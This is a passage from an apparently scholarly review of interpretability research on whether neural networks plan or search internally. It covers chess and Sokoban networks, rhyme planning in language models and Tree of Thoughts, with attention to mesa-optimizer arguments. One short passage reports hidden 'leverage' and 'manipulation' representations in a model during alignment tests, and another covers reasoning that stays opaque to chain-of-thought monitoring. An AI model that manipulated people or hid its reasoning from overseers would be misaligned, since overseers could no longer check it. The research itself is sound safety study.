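Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much of a search a single network can learn to reproduce. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one engine about 8,864 days. They then trained a 16-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

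The network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with search. Memorization cannot explain this, since only about 1 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The result is good evidence for expecting learned heuristics, because people long treated chess as the standard example of a problem that requires looking ahead, and the network played it very well with one forward pass for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position.

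The same experiment also gives some reason to expect advanced systems to search. The network was trained entirely on estimates that Stockfish produced by searching, and Ruoss and colleagues consider a network trained this way unlikely to play much better than Stockfish itself. In their tournament it was rated 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Some of its weaknesses look like a lack of planning. In a winning position, several moves could all get the top score, and the network might switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them. The researchers therefore consulted Stockfish when the five best moves all scored above 99 percent, so the "searchless" player had some help from a search engine in games it was already winning.

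Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers, because a network that carries out a search step by step might need many. With the total number of parameters held constant, puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent for 8 layers, 81.3 for 16 and 79.5 for 32. This fits Millidge's doubts about search inside a forward pass, but only weakly, because the deeper networks were also narrower and a 4-layer network did worse than a 2-layer one, which suggests that depth was not the only thing affecting the scores. They also report that a newer Leela network of similar size beats theirs with less computation, thanks to adaptations specific to chess.

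Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but its results alone can't confirm that it searches internally. Researchers have since begun to look inside chess networks for signs of planning. Vendrov was unsure about a similar case, AlphaZero's network playing without its tree search. He expected that the network doesn't search, but he thought it might go wrong in new situations in ways similar to a search, because it was trained to imitate the results of one.

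## Planning inside networks trained to play games

We can't tell from a network's moves alone whether it plans, so researchers have examined what two game-playing networks compute between receiving the board and choosing a move. One is a small network that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The other is the network from Leela Chess Zero, playing without the engine's tree search.

### What would count as planning

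In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions also required the agent to consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because a network might learn to predict consequences without having a separate part for doing so.

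An agent could meet all three conditions without searching. It might form a single plan, find that the route runs into a wall, and repair that plan without ever having two candidates to compare. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reserves "search" for choosing among several plans, or parts of plans, by their predicted value. The SEARCH premise requires this stronger property.

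### A puzzle that punishes haste

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019 and called it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. It runs its three layers three times per move, so each decision gets nine layers of computation in sequence. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has about 1.3 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The network learned through model-free reinforcement learning, with no simulator to consult and no built-in planning algorithm.

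Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move. The network may have used the extra time to plan, but the improvement could have another cause, such as heuristics that take a few passes to settle. Later researchers looked for the plans directly.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to read some fact from them. If $g$ is the list of activations at one square of the grid, the probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

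$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

and gives the answer with the highest score. Training fits only the weights $w_k$. A probe this simple has little ability to solve the puzzle itself, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already there in the activations.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, in which a box will next leave it and the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it. The probes had only 160 parameters each, and they did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the activations. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict box movements 50 steps in advance with over 90 percent accuracy.

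A network can contain information that it never uses, however, so a successful probe doesn't show that the plan affects the agent's actions. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the activations while the agent played. Adding the probe's own weights for an answer,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

pushes the network towards representing that answer at that square. They built levels with a short route and a long one, wrote "never" along the short route, and wrote the direction of the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they made the same edits with weights from untrained probes.

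| Edited plan | Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and built for the experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit at 24,000 points in difficult levels, and it made a box go in the chosen direction 49.3 percent of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions at each point, at least one worked 82.5 percent of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This could mean that the network evaluates the plans it is given, but Taufeeque and colleagues also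 offer a more mundane explanation, which is that they changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the grid still held the old plan.

### More time, better plans

If the network builds its plans step by step, they should improve when it has longer to work on them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the plans decoded by the probes predicted what the agent went on to do more and more accurately, on average across 1,000 episodes. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from waiting only once its plans were clear enough for the probes to decode.

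Taufeeque and colleagues report that making the agent wait six steps before acting raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percent, though the rate fell slightly with waits longer than 16 steps. On the levels that the agent solved only if it waited first, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. A box placed early can block the way for the others.

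The agent also delays without being forced to, sometimes walking in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves, and the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments in other episodes. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the circles. Training seems to have favoured circling because it gives the network more time to compute before a push it can't undo.

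### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues saw plans form as several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They describe this as parallel bidirectional search. Their evidence for the algorithm was mostly examples, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in the network's weights.

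The network's state has 96 channels, each with one number per grid square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers describe future movement. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and another box down across it afterwards.

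To test whether these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the damage. They erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. There are more path channels, but that does not explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

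Routes start as small activations next to each box and target. The network then applies small grids of weights, called kernels, across the whole board. Plan-extension kernels copy activation from one square to the next in the direction of travel, so a "right" route spreads one square further right each time. Similar kernels extend routes backward from the targets. Other kernels turn the route, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after each push.

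Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation in the path channels, which stops routes from running through walls and lets the network abandon dead ends. The kernels that spread positive activation along a route also spread negative activation, so a collision at one end gradually erases the route back towards the last junction. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back to the junction and weakened the first route, and a second route grew from there to the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

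When the test was repeated on similar moments from 512 levels, removing the negative number kept the neighbouring part of the route from being erased in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term channels. The lower figure may be because short-term channels also use negative numbers for other purposes.

If a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, both routes are active at first. But the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the channel with slightly more activation soon shuts off the other. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The mechanism formed within the first 1 percent of training, and four networks trained from different random starting points developed similar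 channels and kernels.

This is strong evidence for all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. The network forms routes, drops those that lead into walls, and moves according to the routes that remain.

### Did they find a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper and claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches using an objective represented inside it. In 2024 they had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had found no sign of several plans existing at the same time, and had looked for a value attached to each plan without finding one. A probe could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but apparently only because that estimate depends on how many squares the agent is going to cross.

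The later work answers the first of these doubts, since two routes for the same box can clearly be active at once. On the second doubt, Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the activations in the path channels are a kind of value function. Positive activation spreads along a route from targets and negative activation spreads from obstacles, and the network selects the route with the stronger activation.

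If this is a value function, it differs from the training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path channels do not represent length at all. The network normally still picks the shorter route, because routes grow at a fixed speed and the shorter one connects first. To separate length from connection time, the researchers started the network with two half-built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, although the six extra pushes alone would reduce the reward by 0.6. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The network seems to favour the route closest to completion, which in training was nearly always also the shortest.

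Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "an objective represented inside it". The network compares alternatives at run time using a learned criterion. But its preference for short routes results from how fast activation spreads and is not explicitly stored anywhere. The winner-takes-all connections also have fixed biases, so with two equal routes the network can favour "down" over "right" for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. The network's one explicit estimate of future reward probably comes from counting active squares in the path channels, in which case it summarizes the plan and plays no part in choosing it.

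The network seems to search over pieces of routes using a crude learned score. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions, such as two ways of assigning four boxes to four targets. The 2024 result is still evidence against this, and the later paper does not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which comparing complete solutions should prevent.

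The gap between the network's criterion and its reward is a small example of ERROR. Training could not distinguish "shortest" from "first to connect", so the network learned the second. The network does not seem to be an example of SELECTION, however. Once a valid route connects, the winner-takes-all mechanism strengthens it and removes its rivals. Extra time therefore mostly helps the network finish a plan, and there is no sign that it keeps searching for routes with higher activation. Like a version of Wentworth's planner that stops at the first workable plan, it does little to exploit errors in its criterion.

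### Looking ahead in chess

The Leela network is about 80 times larger than the Sokoban network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the Leela network, like AlphaZero's, learned its move preferences from a tree search, so it might have learned to do some of the looking ahead itself.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it, then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, it should have some representation of the rook on h4 before it chooses the knight move.

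The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test each square separately, using a method called activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran the stronger network on the original board while replacing one square's activations at a single layer with those from the altered board. If this makes the correct move much less likely, the network's choice of that move depends on the information stored at that square.

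In the middle layers, the landing square of the player's next move after the first mattered far more than almost any other square. On average, patching it reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, patching the most important remaining square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

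Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels. Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, which here are squares on the board. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first. Cutting this single connection did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together, and in over 10 percent of puzzles it was enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook, could move between. When the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that would move later, but only the connections from its future landing square, the drop was at least as large in 60 percent of puzzles. This suggests that the network computes what the piece could do once it arrives.

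Finally, a probe identified the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

### One line or several

Looking ahead is only part of search. A chess player who thinks "I give up the knight, the pawn takes it, and my rook gives mate" has followed one line of play. To search, the player would also have to follow another line, perhaps starting with a safe queen move, and compare where the two lead. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network makes such comparisons. They used only puzzles that have a single winning first move and that the network gets right, so they had little chance of observing a comparison.

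*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a network considers more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles that have alternative lines. Disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves. Search would explain the switch, but so could two separate heuristics that each favor a different first move. Weakening one heuristic would lead to the other's move, even if the network never compared the final positions.

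*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports "parallel reasoning behavior" in Leela and connects it to the design of the network's output. Leela scores each possible move using only the final activations of the move's start and end squares, so support for many moves can build up at once in different parts of the board. This is a plausible way to consider several moves together, but it would be search only if the support for a move depended on a predicted outcome and not just on how promising the move looks.

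Cruz's other results suggest that the network's look-ahead is patchy. It reaches as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but a probe can recover very little that far ahead. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. Puzzles with such captures made up 83 percent of those in the original study, compared with 47 percent before filtering, and the study's results were weaker on the rest. For some other patterns, no single head has much effect. So the look-ahead may consist partly of mechanisms for particular tactical patterns. It also may not always decide the move. A paper on the same network is titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior: Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

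There is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but the evidence that it compares lines of play by where they lead is suggestive at best, and weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban network compares routes.

### From closed games to other systems

The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce a planner that nobody designed, which settles one question from the earlier theoretical debate. They are weaker evidence about how common such planners are, because Sokoban levels resemble the random mazes that Vendrov named as an exception to his argument against learned search. The network's design also suits the task unusually well, since it keeps a separate state for every square and repeatedly applies the same computation across the whole grid.

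Networks can form plans without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network that has no memory and computes every move in one fixed pass. A probe could read plans from it almost as well as from the recurrent network, and the plans formed over its early and middle layers. The network without memory had more than twice as many parameters but solved 59.4 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6 percent for the recurrent network. Millidge's doubts about planning in a forward pass therefore seem too strong for short routes on a small grid, though the lower score fits his view that a fixed pass is a handicap.

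The learned planner is also fitted to the size of the puzzles it was trained on, so giving it more time does not turn it into a powerful general search. On a long zigzag course, the recurrent network succeeds on grids up to 15×15 but fails on anything larger, however long it runs, because the activation fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 extended its range to 25×25. On a different 40×40 level, multiplying them by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

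These games also leave little room for the error central to the argument about AI values, which is mistaking a terrible plan for a brilliant one. A Lisbon itinerary with an invented hotel can cause that mistake, but a route in these games can't, because the targets are visible on the board and a box is either on one or not.

The method will be hard to apply to something like a travel assistant, because researchers must guess in advance what the network's plans are about. The guess was easy in Sokoban, where every plan concerns where the boxes and the player will go, but a language model's plans could be about almost anything. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

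## Planning in the hidden activations of language models

Latent planning is planning in a network's hidden activations without any written reasoning. Researchers have looked for it in kinds of text where they can make a good guess about what a language model would plan. When a model writes a rhyming poem, for example, a plan for the next line would probably include its last word.

### Reading a future word and using it

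Activations often contain information about words the model has not written yet. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks. Probes could read a few upcoming moves from the activations, though less accurately for moves further ahead. In ordinary text, the information extends only a short way ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes predicting eight tokens (words or word fragments) ahead did about as well as guesses based only on how common each token is.

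Even a very accurate probe would not show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, although counting needs no plan. The same doubt applies to a result in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026). When Llama and Qwen models generated random sequences, the readable information about later items fell sharply with distance but became much stronger as the context filled up. The models may have been following a plan by then, or their output may just have become easier to predict.

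Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning.

The main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "accountant" makes it choose "an", both conditions hold. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so that would be forward planning only.

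Hanna and Ameisen tested whether five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose "a" or "an" to match the next word. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task, models could work out how many dogs were left and still write "there are 1 dog", so the difficulty was in choosing a verb to match the number that came next.

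Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism using transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a model's computation into features that each ideally stand for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they strengthened other features that favour "an". Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. So these mid-sized models had part of the mechanism, but it did not work reliably.

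There are two simpler explanations. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, but when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. They argue that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning.

### Rhyming couplets

The best-known evidence for planning over a longer distance comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In 2025 they gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme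 changed too. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a chosen word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed features in the others, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic has not released the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and other researchers turned to open models.

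Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a case as planning only if suppressing a feature for a future word changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the future word from the output. No feature for "habit" met these conditions. Those features affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme.

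The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for the later "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Nainani and colleagues found that the model could switch between planning and improvising within a single program.

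Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in Qwen-3 when it wrote couplets. The larger models start the second line without much preparation. Near its end, features that mark the end of a line activate and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced that sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning.

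To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under this intervention. They then had the model complete each line while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the earlier words in the altered line had done little to make that rhyme more likely. In a small minority of couplets, they found features for planning a short phrase, such as a "night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night".

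In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and used the difference to push the model from one rhyme to the other. Pushing at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in models that seldom rhymed. Pushing at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

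Ma and Rui tested three model families other than Gemma 2 with activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues used on the chess network. They replaced the activations at one position with those from a first line that ended in a different rhyme. The table gives the share of outputs that used the substituted rhyme when they replaced that position's activations at every layer.

| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at line break |
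|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching only the best single layer at the line break still redirected 63 percent of outputs. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 percent, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Around the thirtieth of the model's 62 layers, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads carry most of the information between them. Probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the large Qwen and Llama models, but patching there did almost nothing, so those models evidently don't use the information at that position.

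### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. Planning and rhyming both tend to improve with size, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and still shows no effect at the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the difference comes from Gemma's design or its training.

The studies also intervene in different places. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is a lot like changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvises, using that word only when it reaches the rhyme, would respond the same way. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning because a line break has no sound. Ma and Rui intervened there but measured only the final rhyme, so they tested forward planning but not whether the model prepares for the rhyme.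 They also caution that the model might not normally use the information at the line break, and might respond to it only because they inserted it.

Some tests of backward planning are stricter than others. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had 23 models fill in the missing word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might write "trick", which rhymes with "brick" in the missing first line. All 23 recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during their test, so the altered line had to make that rhyme more likely than the push alone did.

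The looser test counts any hint in the line, including one in the last few words. A model that prepared for "night" only when it wrote "in the" could pass without planning the whole line. So the two results are compatible if most of these models prepare for a rhyme shortly before they reach it.

Two studies of how models choose between "a" and "an" may disagree because they address different questions. Maar and colleagues looked at whether a planned word has any influence on the article, and could shift the choice in all 23 models by pushing them towards a different answer. Hanna and Ameisen looked at whether that influence is strong enough to produce the right article, and found reliable planning only at 14 billion parameters.

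### The limit of a single forward pass

The fixed length of a forward pass limits how much a language model can work out before it has to write something. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. In a standard transformer, any longer sequence of reasoning must pass through the written text. Opaque serial depth is the most the architecture allows, and the computations a model learns in training may fall well short of it.

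In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models plan in one forward pass. Their task is like a transport map with several lines of equal length running out from a central station. The model gets a list of the links between stations and the name of a terminus, and must name the first stop on the way there. The lines all look alike from the centre, so the model must follow the links along the whole line.

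A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to plan three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B planned five steps ahead after extra training on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 planned seven steps ahead with a few examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off. Success was defined generously, as any performance clearly above chance.

The models' design seems to allow planning further ahead than they learned to. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, although models trained on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing. In earlier research by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass when their training mixed short problems with long ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the procedure. Training rewarded only a correct final answer, so a procedure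 that followed the links halfway got no reward. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this kind of obstacle, noting that half a search algorithm may be useless. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out each step solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

The small transformer also appears to solve the task without much comparison. When there are three or more lines, its attention concentrates on the links between the terminus and the centre, which suggests that the model works backwards from the terminus. Only one line leads back from there, so the model can find the answer without exploring the others. This is planning without search, if planning means working out steps towards a goal.

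### Models that loop in hidden space

Other designs allow longer hidden computations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a language model that refines a passage over repeated steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Its opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard Gemma model if nobody can read the states between steps, but 1.1 times if people can.

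Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats part of its own computation. Two layers process the text, a block of four layers then runs over and over, and two final layers produce the output. If $h_0$ is the state after the first two layers, $R$ is the repeated block and $C$ is the output stage, then

$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i)).$$

Here $p_i$ gives the probability of each possible next token if the model stopped after $i$ repetitions. With 30 repetitions, Huginn applies 124 layers in sequence. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so each $p_i$ is a prediction the model could have output.

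In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) used this to follow Huginn through 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. On a question about how starfish are classified, the model first spread its probability fairly evenly over the options, then gave the most to "fish", and finally to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps and a different one later led for at least three steps and became the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases.

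In 72 percent of the cases where the model backtracked, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25 percent, but a third seems a fairer baseline because their breakdown covers only the three wrong options. The new answer was correct 52 percent of the time. They also report 34 percent higher accuracy in cases with backtracking than in those without. This is presumably a relative difference, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without backtracking at about 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

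Cui and Ye call this process search. They point out that the model settled sooner when they replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, and never settled when they removed the correct answer. (They put the difference in settling time at 54 percent, but describe it in two ways that do not agree.)

These observations also fit a simpler process in which the model's reading of the question gradually improves. Someone watching a blurred photograph sharpen might first see a dog and then a fox, without considering one animal after another. The viewer would decide sooner if the two animals looked less alike, and might stay unsure if the picture showed neither. The probabilities show which answer the model would give at each step, but not whether it evaluated "fish" and rejected it or simply extracted more information from the question.

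Huginn also didn't have to generate any candidates, because the question included all four. If choosing among them counts as search, it is a very small search, no larger than a game-playing agent's choice among four joystick directions.

### Candidates without a value for each plan

Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet comes somewhat closer to search, since the model itself produced two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and represented both at once. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model used "habit" instead. But it may have favored "rabbit" only because that word was more strongly associated with "carrot" and "grab it". The experiment provides no evidence that the model worked out how each line would read and chose the better one. The same doubt applies to the switches between lines of play that Cruz observed in chess.

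*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic paper on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a small set of internal representations for words the model is ready to say but may never write. In tests of the model's alignment, "leverage" and "manipulation" sometimes appeared among them when the written output contained no such reasoning. Suppressing this set of representations left the model fluent but made it worse at complex internal reasoning. This is good evidence that hidden reasoning within a single forward pass affects what a capable model does. The representations also compete to some extent for limited room, and this competition could determine which concepts the model uses without the model ranking any plans by their expected results.

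A model that chooses a goal word and prepares a sentence for it is planning, but the SEARCH premise requires a system that compares very many plans by how well they score. To show even a small search of that kind, researchers would need to find two plans active at the same time, change only the model's estimate of how well one would turn out, and see whether the model chose differently. The work on Sokoban came fairly close, with activation along each route acting as a crude score. None of the experiments on language models identifies such a score for a whole plan.

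## Whether chain-of-thought reasoning is search

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text, often called a trace, can include abandoned attempts and judgments about why they failed. A trace therefore seems to show several candidates and some evaluation of each, which are hard to find in hidden activations. Whether it is a search depends on which parts of a search it contains and whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

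### The parts of a search

A search generates candidates, evaluates them, chooses which to pursue, and backtracks when one fails. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, also separates two kinds of evaluation. One estimates how promising a partial solution is, as when a chess player judges how strong a position is. The other tests whether a finished solution meets the goal, as when the player checks whether a position is checkmate.

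Sharon describes chain of thought as linear, because a model commits to each step once it has written it. This description fits the short chains that earlier models wrote when prompted to reason step by step, but it fits reasoning models less well, since they often reverse an earlier step in their traces.

### One puzzle solved two ways

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) gives a rough count of nearly 13,000 possible expressions for any four numbers. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built an explicit search for this game around GPT-4. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, it could go like this:

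1. GPT-4 proposes first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10) and 4 + 9 = 13 (leaving 10, 13 and 13).
2. GPT-4 rates each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over. It may try a few quick combinations, or judge that the numbers are too big or too small.
3. An ordinary program keeps the five best-rated results, and GPT-4 proposes next steps from each.
4. After three steps each branch has one number left. The branch that began with 13 − 9 = 4 can continue with 10 − 4 = 6 and end with 4 × 6 = 24.

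This search never has to backtrack because it keeps several branches open at once. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version that follows the most promising branch until the model rates it hopeless, then returns to the previous step.

A reasoning model might solve the same puzzle in a single trace: "4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Adding them gives 36, and 13 + 13 − 10 is 16. This isn't working. Try 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24."

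In this invented trace, the model generates two first steps, abandons one, backtracks and checks the final answer. Choice is the least evident part of search here, because the model never compares the two first steps and stops at the first solution that works. No program tracks the remaining options, so the model could try 4 + 9 again or never think of 13 − 9.

Yao and colleagues tested several methods on 100 fairly hard games:

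| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| Any correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one branch | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five branches | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after the first step. Keeping just one branch raised the success rate from 4 to 45 percent, so comparing candidates at each step helped a lot even without a wide search. The full search was small compared with those of game-playing programs. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 partial solutions per game and called the model four times for each. These results date from May 2023, before reasoning models, so the 4 percent success rate is weak evidence of what a reasoning model can do in a single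 chain.

### Traces that training made longer

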